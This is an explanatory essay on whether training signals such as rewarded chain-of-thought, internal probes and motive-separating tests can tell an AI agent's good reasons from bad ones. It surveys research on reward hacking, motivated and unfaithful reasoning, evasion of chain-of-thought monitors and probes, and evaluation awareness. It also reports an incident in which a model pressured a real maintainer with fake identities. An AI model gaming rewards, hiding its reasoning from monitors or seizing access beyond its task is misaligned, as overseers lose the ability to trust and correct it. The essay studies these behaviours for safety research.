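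## Whether stated reasons can serve as a training signal

An overseer who scores only actions can't tell why the migration agent took administrator rights. But a language model usually writes out its reasoning before it acts, and process supervision could cover that text too. Suppose the agent writes that it needs permanent rights because an eight-hour grant would expire mid-copy. The overseer could reward that reason and penalise the agent when it writes that spare access may come in useful one day.

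### When a written reason is the real one

This remedy works only if the written reason caused the action. An engineer can check this by changing the situation. If an agent says it needs permanent rights because the copy takes ten hours, it should stop asking for them when the copy takes ten minutes. It should also make the same request whether or not anyone will review the accounts, since its reasoning never mentioned a review. If it fails either check, something other than the written reason influenced its request.

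The condition doesn't have to hold every time for the reward to help. Take the earlier success rates of 80% with extra access and 60% without it, and suppose the overseer adds 0.5 whenever the agent gives a good reason. A restrained agent states its real reason and averages 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. An agent that likes access for its own sake gives a good-sounding reason in a fraction $h$ of attempts and admits the real one in the rest, so it averages

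$$0.8 + 0.5h$$

The restrained agent scores higher as long as $h$ is below 0.6. But $h$ can rise during training, because the agent that likes access can raise its score by writing better reasons while still wanting the same things. Once $h$ passes 0.6, training favours that agent, while the overseer sees mostly good reasons.

### Shortcuts that the reasoning leaves out

Models sometimes give reasons that did not cause their answers, even when doing so brings them no benefit. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) gave small models mathematics problems with the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. The reward depended on the final answer, and a 3-billion-parameter model learned to copy the number. When the researchers replaced it with a wrong number, the model failed, so the number was causing its answers.

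The reasoning still looked like an attempt to solve the problem. Asked how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form, a model calculated −20, noted that this was clearly incorrect, and wrote that on re-evaluation the answer was 24, the number in the ID. The team also stopped models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. In the cube problem, the model could already answer 24 before it had written anything that led to that number, so the later text can't have produced the answer.

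This early-answer test identified copied answers better than a 72-billion-parameter model that read the full reasoning and relied mostly on spotting logical errors. Reward from such an overseer would have taught the models to correct their arithmetic. The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves, so their results show that such reasoning can occur, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

Larger models mention what influenced them more often, but mostly in their private reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer of one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its private reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, in both places in about 32%, and in neither in 11.8%. Models therefore mentioned the hint in their private reasoning in nearly nine cases out of ten,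 and in their visible answer in about one in three. An overseer would learn much more from the private reasoning, although a model can mention a hint without saying that the hint decided its answer.

A model that doesn't mention a hint hasn't necessarily given a false reason either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) claims that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to think of different arguments, and those arguments might then produce the answer. Similarly, an agent that likes having access might think of every consideration in favour of permanent rights, and those considerations might lead it to request them. Its written reasons would be genuine causes of the request, but if they had failed, the agent would have found others. The engineer would have to check many situations to discover this.

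### Reasoning towards a fixed conclusion

Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for when a person has an outcome in mind and works towards it, playing up the points in its favour and playing down the rest. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) distinguishes this from unfaithful reasoning. A chain of thought can record exactly how a model reached its decision and still mislead a reader if that process was biased.

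Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in five settings. In one they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, and in the others for a harmless preference, such as taking a smaller payment now over a larger one later. They then gave the model a constitution, a list of written principles, that asked for the opposite. The longer they had trained the model, the less it followed the constitution and the more its reasoning distorted the principles to fit what it did. In one case it justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the essay would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

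The effect appeared in the harmless settings too, so it seems to come from any conflict between trained behaviour and later instructions. However, in those settings Howe and Carroll asked the model to give the answer it thought correct before working through the constitution, which may have encouraged it to justify that answer afterwards. When they instead told the model simply to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

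They also tested whether such reasoning would fool an overseer. An untrained copy of the same model judged each response once with the reasoning and once without. As training went on, there were more cases in which the copy correctly rejected the answer alone but approved it after reading the reasoning. A more capable overseer, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most two of 60 cases at any point in training.

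A good enough reader can therefore see through this kind of reasoning, at least when a small model writes it. Howe and Carroll doubt that companies will pay for such readers, since monitors are commonly small, cheap models. Cost matters at least as much in training, where an overseer's mistakes would also do more damage because each one would reward the model for a misleading argument.

### Three reasons for the same rules

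Howe and Carroll showed their model its constitution only after training. A developer might get better results by teaching a model good reasons before it encounters a faulty reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, avoid harm, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The rules about America and cheese served as markers, because the original model had neither preference. The constitutions differed mainly in the reason they gave for following the rules.

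| Constitution | Reason given for not helping anyone cause serious harm |
|---|---|
| Bare rules | None |
| Assigned rules | The constitution assigns the rule, and no further reason is needed |
| Value-grounded rules | America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI |

The researchers trained a separate model on each constitution. Each model first learned from invented documents about its rules. It then learned to imitate answers that the original model had written when given the constitution, and the researchers kept only examples whose reasoning and answer both fitted the constitution. Finally, during reinforcement learning, another model scored its answers without considering the chain of thought. Where the constitution gave a reason, some questions were about why the model behaved as it did, and the model was rewarded only if it gave that reason.

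This training changed the reasons the models stated. After recommending IBM over Fujitsu, the assigned-rules model said that Rule 4 required it to favour American companies, while the value-grounded model described the benefits to American industry. The training also made the models safer at first. When the researchers rewrote harmful requests as mathematics problems, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to about 8% of them, while the trained models did so for no more than 1.4%.

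Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded all the models for answering harmful requests in this disguise, while still penalising them for answering the plain versions. Within 60 steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers to the disguised requests rose from 8% to 82%. The models with constitutions had reached 60% by then, and were about level with the original by step 120. When some of the reward still came from following the constitution, the rate rose more slowly but reached 65% by step 120. The rule against harm doesn't seem to explain the delay, since a model that had learned a constitution without that rule was slowed about as much.

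The models with constitutions also wrote different reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve. The models with constitutions had probably learned to consult their rules before answering, and kept doing so when the reward favoured an answer the rules forbade. Reminding them of their constitution did not bring their rate of harmful answers close to its starting level.

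The reason behind the rules made little difference. The value-grounded model explained away the rule against harm about as often as the others, and in similar ways. When given a disguised request about using stolen credit cards, the value-grounded model reasoned that the user was only asking for an analysis, while the assigned-rules model reasoned that the crime was not lethal.

A second experiment rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. On one set of tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The assigned-rules and value-grounded models also learned to cheat, and the difference between them was no larger than the difference between repeated runs. Mixing in questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a measure of success, did not reduce the cheating. On another set of tasks, monitors caught fewer of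 the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's. Character training did have some lasting effect, since these models still cheated about half as often as the original on tasks unlike those in training.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to give a particular reason for its rules, on demand and in its own words, without that reason restraining it much. It doesn't show that rewarding good reasons in the chain of thought would have failed. An overseer looking for good reasons would not have approved "just a small weapon", and Khursheed and colleagues point out that a monitor could look for this kind of argument during training. The researchers trained one small model once on each constitution and openly rewarded the harmful behaviour, which no ordinary developer would do. Loyalty to America is also an unusual reason to avoid harm, and a different value might have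 restrained the model better.

### Whether explaining the reasons helps

A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported better results from teaching reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in invented scenarios that tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Some scenarios concern power directly, because misbehaving would let the model avoid shutdown. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases on average, and training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%.

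The researchers then generated new examples with extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and removed those instructions before training. The AI still resisted the temptation in every example, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. Training on the best of these sets reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

A different set of examples worked just as well with far less text. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI itself faces no temptation. The most important step in making them was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 times higher.

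Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in training examples matter more than the actions. But the extra instructions and the rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons. They also switched off the model's private reasoning in these examples, so their "reasoning" is the explanation a user sees. Their result is about learning by imitating good explanations, and it doesn't show that a developer can safely reward a chain of thought for containing good reasons.

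Li and colleagues, also in 2026, compared bare rules with the same rules accompanied by the values behind them. Khursheed and colleagues report Li and colleagues' finding that explaining the values made a model less likely to reinterpret its rules as an excuse for breaking them. Khursheed and colleagues found this kind of reinterpretation in more than nine out of ten harmful answers, whichever constitution the model had learned.

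Differences in the training that followed the teaching explain much of the apparent conflict. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the model had already learned to favour. They say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating. Li and colleagues tested models without further training that rewarded breaking the rules. Khursheed and colleagues added such training, and it largely overrode the teaching on the behaviour it rewarded.

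Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show how little contrary training this can take. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares work out fairly, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted both motives equally well.

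When the researchers tested a model of about 110 billion parameters on cases where the two motives led to different choices, its choices depended on which documents it had read. The version that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version that had read about cheap crews chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the training examples (2%) with ones that favoured the other motive and repeated the training. The first version now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

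Yet the model that had mostly stopped following the charter still endorsed it in conversation about as much as before. The team trained another model with reinforcement learning instead of imitation and let it reason before answering. This model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. They ran most versions only once, and the invented world is much simpler than a real job. Still, the result suggests that an agent might learn to take extra access even if only one migration in fifty clearly rewarded it.

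Later reward can't explain all of the disagreement, though. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between their three constitutions even before they rewarded any rule-breaking, whereas Li and colleagues found that explaining values helped. The two teams used different tests and constitutions, and a single training run for each constitution could easily hide a modest benefit. Explaining reasons probably helps a model behave well in situations its training didn't cover, but neither study gives reason to expect this effect to last if the model is then rewarded for doing the opposite.

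### Why developers leave the chain of thought unrewarded

Developers already read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. In one training run for a leading reasoning model, OpenAI found that GPT-4o, given only a suitable prompt, was very effective at spotting reward hacking in the model's reasoning. But *CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., 2025) reports that penalising a model for bad reasoning can teach it to stop showing that reasoning while it continues to misbehave. Developers who reward a model for stating good reasons therefore risk losing one of the best available ways to discover when its reasons are bad.

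For this reason, many developers try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model to treat its chain of thought as a private space, where nobody will punish it for what it thinks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal. Khursheed and colleagues followed this practice by scoring only their models' answers.

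Companies have not always managed to keep the chain of thought out of the training signal. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the training signal in around 8% of episodes. This was at least the company's second such accident. OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had also been able to see the reasoning of models in training, but it found no clear damage to its ability to monitor them. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

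Scoring only a model's final answer still affects its reasoning, because training also reinforces the reasoning that led to a high-scoring answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training a model to produce safe-looking answers can make its reasoning look safe too, even if the grader never sees the reasoning. Similarly, if an overseer objects when the migration agent's final report says it likes having access, the agent might learn to leave this out of its private notes as well.

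Monitoring may also become harder for reasons unrelated to the reward. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a 2026 commentary, OpenAI acknowledges that its Astra model is harder to monitor than an earlier one. Astra can do more without writing its reasoning down and has more control over what it writes. OpenAI attributes this to greater capability and says it did not put direct pressure on the chain of thought. If that is right, avoiding such pressure protects something that is becoming less useful. This weakens the case for avoiding it, but also makes written reasons a worse training signal.

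The practice also does not rule out all training on reasoning. In a method called deliberative alignment, developers show a model its safety rules, have it reason about them, and then train it to reason the same way without seeing the rules. The model learns by imitating whole examples, and in the original version the judge in the later reinforcement learning could not see the reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues used a similar imitation stage, so their models had practised reasoning from their rules before they learned to explain those rules away.

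### The case for rewarding it anyway

The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes a cautious case for using more of these signals in training. Every training method relies on an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, including a judge's opinion of the final answer. The essay quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but not on what lies behind it. Nanda argues that whether a model acted for the right reasons may be easier to specify from its internals than from its behaviour, and that how well such training works is an empirical question.

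Bronson Schoen, another researcher, objects that developers need to keep at least one detector out of training. Developers who train only on behaviour can check the chain of thought to find out whether the model has really improved, but if they also train on the chain of thought, they have to examine the activity inside the network instead. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any technique that seems to work unless somebody has already shown that it makes models hide things, which puts the burden of proof in the wrong place.

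The essay illustrates the value of an unused detector with an example from Matt MacDermott. Suppose that 90% of a developer's ideas for training would produce a misaligned AI, and that a test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains against the test and the AI can easily learn to get round it, a pass means nothing, and the chance that the AI is aligned stays at 10%. If the developer instead trains without the test and throws away any AI that fails it, the chance that a surviving AI is aligned is

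$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

The company might learn more about the migration agent's motives by reading its stated reasons after training than by rewarding good reasons during training. This advantage would shrink if the company kept adjusting the training until an agent gave good reasons, because the test would then shape the agents too.

The harm from rewarding the chain of thought also depends on what else is rewarded. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, separate the reward for the reasoning text from the reward for the final output. They predict that models will become harder to monitor when the two conflict, which happens when text that scores well cannot truthfully describe the thinking that produces a high-scoring output. A reward for writing in capital letters causes no conflict, since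 a model can describe any plan in capitals. In some process supervision, they say, the two rewards support each other, because sound written steps lead to better answers. In their experiments on two kinds of task, models became harder to monitor only when the rewards conflicted. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise, which may explain why some earlier studies found no hidden reasoning.

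By this account, rewarding the migration agent for good reasons is dangerous as long as the final check favours extra access. The agent would then score highest by taking the access and writing that the job required it. The company would first have to repair the check so that restraint didn't lower the agent's score. Rewarding good reasons would then no longer push the agent to give false ones, but an agent that liked access could still write the same reason as one that didn't, and get the same reward.

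## Which signals could tell good reasons from bad ones

Suppose two migration agents both take permanent administrator rights, and both write that the copy will outlast an eight-hour grant. One wants the rights for the copy. The other likes having access and has learned what to write. A signal that could teach the better motive has to pass a test with two parts:

1. Does it give the two agents different scores for the same action?
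2. Does it keep doing so once developers train an agent on it?

Let $S_n$ be the signal's score after $n$ rounds of training on it. The test concerns the gap

$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}[S_n \mid s, a, \text{good motive}] - \mathbb{E}[S_n \mid s, a, \text{bad motive}]$$

for the same situation $s$ and action $a$. A signal passes if $\Delta_0$ is above zero and $\Delta_n$ stays there. If developers use a signal only to check an AI and never to train it, a positive $\Delta_0$ is enough.

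| Signal | Different scores for different reasons? | Still different after training on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome scores | No, if both agents get the same result | There is no difference to keep |
| Step scores | No, if both take the same steps | There is no difference to keep |
| Advance approval | No, if both make the same proposal | There is no difference to keep |
| Written reasons | Yes, as long as the text gives the real cause | Often not, if the rest of the reward favours the bad motive |
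| Situations built to separate motives | Not for one action, but the agents act differently across a set of situations | Probably for a liking for access, but not for a desire for reward |
| Readings of internal activity | Possibly, if the reading tracks the motive | Unsettled, and it depends on the training method |

Outcome scores, step scores and advance approval can still prevent a lot of harm, since an overseer can penalise the permanent grant whatever the agent's reason for it. But they can't distinguish good reasons from bad ones here, because they depend only on things the two agents have in common.

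### Rewards that depend only on visible behaviour

Steven Byrnes argues that such rewards do something worse than leave the motive open. He calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on what an AI visibly does and on the state of the world. This covers automatic checks, human ratings and the models that developers train to imitate those ratings. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

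1. An AI learns to follow a rule only by sometimes breaking it and losing reward.
2. No overseer catches every breach, and subtle ones are especially easy to miss.
3. The rewards therefore fit "follow the rule" imperfectly, and fit "follow the rule unless you can get away with breaking it" better.
4. A capable learner can represent the exception and will come to favour whatever fits the rewards better.
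5. So the AI learns to avoid getting caught.

An overseer can only penalise the lies it catches, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. If a very capable AI learns to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying, Byrnes expects it to want power if it could get it safely. A copy of itself outside the laboratory, with money and computers, would help it with almost any goal. His claim about what the AI would want doesn't depend on whether such an opportunity ever comes.

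An invented example shows how large the pressure might be. Suppose breaking a rule gains the agent 0.2 if nobody notices and costs it 1 if somebody does. With a chance $c$ of detection, the average gain is

$$0.2(1-c) - c = 0.2 - 1.2c$$

which is positive only if $c$ is below one in six. An overseer who catches 90% of breaches makes the agent lose 0.88 on average when it breaks the rule at random, so training soon discourages this. Now suppose that the agent can recognise one opportunity in twenty as completely safe. If it breaks the rule only then, it gains 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per opportunity over an agent that never does. The third premise holds, but by a small margin.

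Byrnes argues that the simpler rule need not win even when the margin is this small, because simplicity decides only between motives that fit the rewards equally well, and learners already cope with exceptions. A game-playing program can learn that touching Pac-Man's ghosts is bad except when they turn blue. But that exception comes up in every game and is worth many points, whereas a gain of 0.01 could be lost in the noise of training. Byrnes's argument is strongest where safe breaches are common and profitable.

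The argument also assumes a future AI that learns and plans as Byrnes thinks the human brain does, and so can succeed with a new kind of plan on the first try. He thinks the argument applies equally to future language models if their ability comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. He says today's models instead get most of their ability, and much of their good behaviour, from imitating human text.

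For the same reason, Byrnes doesn't expect short training episodes to keep an AI's goals short-term. His example is a ten-year-old with a thirty-year career plan. This comparison with a person applies to a language model only if the model learns in the brain-like way.

A commenter replies that overseers only have to be good enough that the AI can't exploit them systematically, and that developers could use each trustworthy AI to help oversee the next. Byrnes concedes that capable assistants might stop an AI from sliding gradually from flattery into manipulation. He still expects the AI to want to break the rules when it can, because the assistants will miss something.

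Byrnes places his hope in rewards that also depend on what happens inside the AI. He thinks human social instincts work roughly this way, with the brain responding to its own thoughts as well as to their visible results. Another commenter objects that the same argument applies to any imperfect reading of the AI's internals, since the AI could learn to be sincere except when it can fake the internal sign of sincerity. Byrnes partly agrees, because his argument applies to at least one kind of reward based on internals, a reward for curiosity. He has not yet explained which kinds it would not apply to.

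### Training on internal activity

The usual tool for such a reward is a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the simplest kind with an imaginary AI that has three neurons. Researchers record the activity while the AI thinks about cats in many contexts and find that it averages [0.8, 0, 0.35]. These numbers define a direction, and the probe can score any new activity $h$ by how far it points that way:

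$$0.8\,h_1 + 0\,h_2 + 0.35\,h_3$$

A probe for thoughts about cats gives activity of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] a score of 0.665, so the AI is probably thinking about cats, while [0, 0.9, 0.1] scores only 0.035. A probe for whether the AI likes having access would work the same way, if researchers had examples in which they knew the AI's motive.

A model's internal activity can contain information that its written reasoning leaves out. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* mentions a training episode in which Claude Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader but wrote none of this in its scratchpad. Reading internal activity can therefore distinguish two agents that write identical text.

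Whether it would go on separating them depends on how developers train with it. Let $r_\theta(y)$ be the probe's score when a network with weights $\theta$ writes the text $y$. Changing the weights affects the average score in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(y)\big]$$

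The term with $\log \pi_\theta$ makes text that scores well more likely. The term with $\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta$ changes the activity behind a given text so that the probe scores it higher. That could improve the motive, but it could also move the same motive into activity the probe doesn't measure. Ordinary policy-gradient training treats the score as a constant, which removes the second term, so it doesn't directly train the network to fool the probe. This partly answers the objection that an AI would game an internal reading just as it games an audit.

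The AI can still influence a probe's reading through the text it writes. The *Obfuscation Atlas* trained models against a deception probe, and one way they evaded it was to write a false rationale that made them look honest to the probe. The models' internal representations also drifted during reinforcement learning that rewarded bad behaviour, which made the probe less accurate. Such drift can make the signal less reliable even when training does not reward the drift itself.

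Leaving out the second term also makes motives harder to change. Reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same task, so a probe reading that is the same on every attempt cancels out. If the migration agent likes access equally whatever it does, penalising that liking has no effect. A penalty that applies only when the agent takes the rights discourages taking them, but in the example with two weights it would lower the response to task need along with the liking for power. The probe helps most if the agent's thinking varies, so that it sometimes takes the rights for the copy and sometimes for later access. Training that adjusts the network's activity directly could reach a motive that never varies, but it also teaches the network to produce misleading probe readings.

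To get around this, researchers have proposed retraining the probe as the network's concepts change, or training it on bad behaviour that is easy to catch and testing whether it recognises subtler cases. They could also let the probe's warning reach the AI while it is still working, so that it learns to change course. But if researchers retrain the probe often, an AI trained to score well on the current version may learn that a new one would lower its score, and so have a reason to resist the change.

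Other methods translate a model's internal activity into readable text, as Anthropic has trained Claude to do with its own. A monitor could use such translations to check a model after training, when no optimization pressure pushes the model to defeat them. A training signal would have to be more reliable than a monitor, because over thousands of updates the model would learn to exploit the signal's mistakes.

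The readings may improve quickly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that networks are far easier to read than most researchers believed. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron units examined seemed to have one main function. *I Can See Everything* describes the work as important but unlikely to have brought a general solution close. A neuron that responds only to administrator rights would show that an agent was thinking about them, but both agents in the opening example do that. An agent's motive depends on what the thought leads to in other situations.

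### Situations that separate motives

Researchers can test an agent's motives by offering it power that doesn't help with its task. For example, a company could give the agent a job that needs only read access to one folder, but also make permanent administrator rights available. An agent that wants those rights only when a task requires them has no use for them here, but an agent that likes having access would take them. So might an agent with a habit of accepting whatever the permissions screen offers. Changing how the screen looks should weaken that habit without affecting a liking for access. An agent that misjudged the job would also take the rights, so the researchers should ask it beforehand which permissions it thinks the job needs.

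Another way is to compare what the agent does with and without review. It does the same job twice, once when an engineer will review the accounts afterwards and once when nobody will. If it takes more access without the review, its restraint depended on being reviewed, as it would for an agent that wants approval or is hiding a long-term goal. If it behaves the same both times, the result is harder to interpret. The agent may have a good motive, it may like access and see no reason to hide it, or it may not believe the review is off.

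A third kind of test changes one of the agent's beliefs and nothing else about the situation. Højmark and colleagues, for example, changed what o3 believed about its grader. For the migration agent, the test could change its belief about how long the copy takes. This is the most precise of the tests because each candidate motive implies which beliefs should affect the agent's actions, but it works only if the agent accepts the new belief.

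All of these tests depend on comparing two versions of a situation, which researchers haven't always done. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and had no hypotheses or control conditions. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, for instance, the researchers closed off the model's other options. Aengus Lynch, who led that study, replied that it was important to show people what the risks look like. That is a good reason for a demonstration, since one example proves the behaviour is possible. To learn why a model blackmails someone, researchers also need versions in which blackmail gains it nothing.

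Developers could include these situations in training as well as in tests. Training on jobs that offer useless power should weaken an AI's liking for access, just as mazes with the cheese away from the corner weakened the mouse's preference for the corner. Byrnes doubts that this works for capable AIs, which he compares to a prisoner who is harshly punished each time he tries to escape. The punishment teaches the prisoner which escapes fail, but he still wants to leave, and he will go if a riot leaves the gates open and the guards dead. An AI caught in a staged temptation would likewise learn to recognise that kind of trap, so Byrnes recommends such traps as a check and not as the main way to give an AI good motives.

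The comparison with a prisoner assumes that the desire exists before the punishment. A prisoner already wanted freedom, but an AI might come to like having access during the same training that penalises it, and early penalties could keep that liking from forming. Byrnes's argument is more convincing for an AI that already wants reward or has a long-term goal, because such an AI can use every staged temptation to learn about the overseer.

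### A replay with a real target

An incident in 2026 gave researchers a chance to change one belief in a case where a model had already misbehaved. In July, AISI was testing how well AI agents could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the usual cyber safeguards were off. AISI found that agents had gone beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 separate actions, nearly all of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed and did no harm.

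Gaining influence over someone else's project counts as a power-seeking action, but the model may have done it innocently, thinking that the project and its maintainer were part of the simulation. If that belief allowed the attack, correcting it should have made attacks rarer.

AISI (2026) published its investigation in October. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When asked separately, the model often agreed that the attack would be harmful, yet it went ahead when the researchers let it continue.

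In its written reasoning, the model tended to conclude wrongly that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI regards this as motivated reasoning. The one-sided errors support that interpretation, since a model that was honestly confused should sometimes make the opposite mistake. They aren't conclusive, because a model trained mostly in simulations might reasonably start out expecting another one. But that expectation doesn't explain why a model would acknowledge the harm when asked and disregard it when acting.

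The replay therefore makes the innocent explanation less likely, but it doesn't show which other motive the model had. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model turned to the outside project after its first attempts at the task had failed. This fits an agent that wants success by any means, or one that wants reward, better than one that likes access for its own sake. To tell the first two apart, researchers would have to change another of the model's beliefs, for example by telling it that the data would no longer count towards its score. AISI cautions that written reasoning can't establish what drove the model, and that finding out would take more experiments and more information about its training.

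The situation alone didn't determine the behaviour. Kumari writes that in Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. However, AISI found similar behaviour in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a range of related scenarios.

Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as in this incident, and that it has since added a task with no permitted solution. Such a task helps distinguish an agent that respects its limits, which has to report failure, from one that wants success by any means, which has to break them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's internal systems would have flagged the behaviour, although one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable. A model may also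 leave no written reasoning for a monitor to catch. In separate work on cheating, AISI found that every model it tested had tried to cheat, and that models often did so without reasoning about it in their chain of thought.

### When the model suspects a test

The October replay edited the summary that Mythos 5 read, but the model may not have believed the new version. A test designer might also write that the target is real, and a model that suspected a test could agree that attacking a real person would be harmful and still regard this target as part of an exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that researchers didn't yet know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

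Good behaviour is also hard to interpret when a model may suspect it is being tested. Newer Claude models attacked less often, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether this was due to better training or to the models noticing the evaluation. Anthropic found that biased reasoning declined across its successive models and suggests that new training environments are the reason. Both better training and noticing the evaluation could have lowered the attack rate, and the lower rate alone can't show how much each contributed.

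Running more tests does not solve this. Suppose an agent that likes access takes useless rights on 60% of jobs, while an agent with the good motive takes them by mistake on 5%. If an agent goes through ten jobs without taking any, the result is about 5,700 times more likely from the good agent:

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.40}\right)^{10} \approx 5{,}700$$

Now suppose the agent that likes access has a 5% chance of recognising the tests and imitating the good agent throughout. The good agent is then only about 20 times more likely than the other to produce ten clean jobs, and testing a hundred jobs would barely raise that ratio. If the chance of recognition is 50%, the ratio can never exceed 2. Beyond a certain point, researchers learn more by making the tests harder to recognise than by adding tests.

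In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed instances of sabotage. This result is more credible because the models couldn't reliably tell the tests from real use, although Souly and colleagues still list the models' awareness of testing among the limits of their method.

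Researchers can also read a model's internal activity. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that corresponded to suspecting it was being evaluated, and subtracted it while the model worked. The model's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%, so the original score apparently depended partly on its suspicion. Some of the increase may come from the intervention, because changing internal activity can disturb other things too. But using an internal reading this way avoids the problems of training on one, because the model is never rewarded for defeating it.

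### Steering flawed rewards towards a safer motive

If no signal reliably separates good motives from bad ones, developers might still influence which bad motive a flawed reward strengthens. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that, before reinforcement learning begins, developers give an AI a fairly harmless motive for exploiting flawed rewards. When the AI later exploits one, training would strengthen this motive instead of a desire for power. The name comes from the channel that lets excess water past a dam without damaging it.

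The proposed motive is a wish to score well on the current task, by whatever standard the developers describe. The score is something like the grade the work deserves, so the AI would gain nothing by tampering with the record. The AI should care only about the current task, believe what developers tell it about scoring, and be content once it has full marks. Developers could describe the motive in the AI's written principles or in invented documents, and train the AI on examples of reasoning that expresses it.

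Once the AI is in use, developers would tell it that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does. Suppose the migration agent learned to take permanent rights because the final check rewarded doing so. If it took them for the score, it no longer has that reason, and its other motives can determine what it does. This wouldn't stop an agent that likes access for its own sake or wants the rights for a long-term goal.

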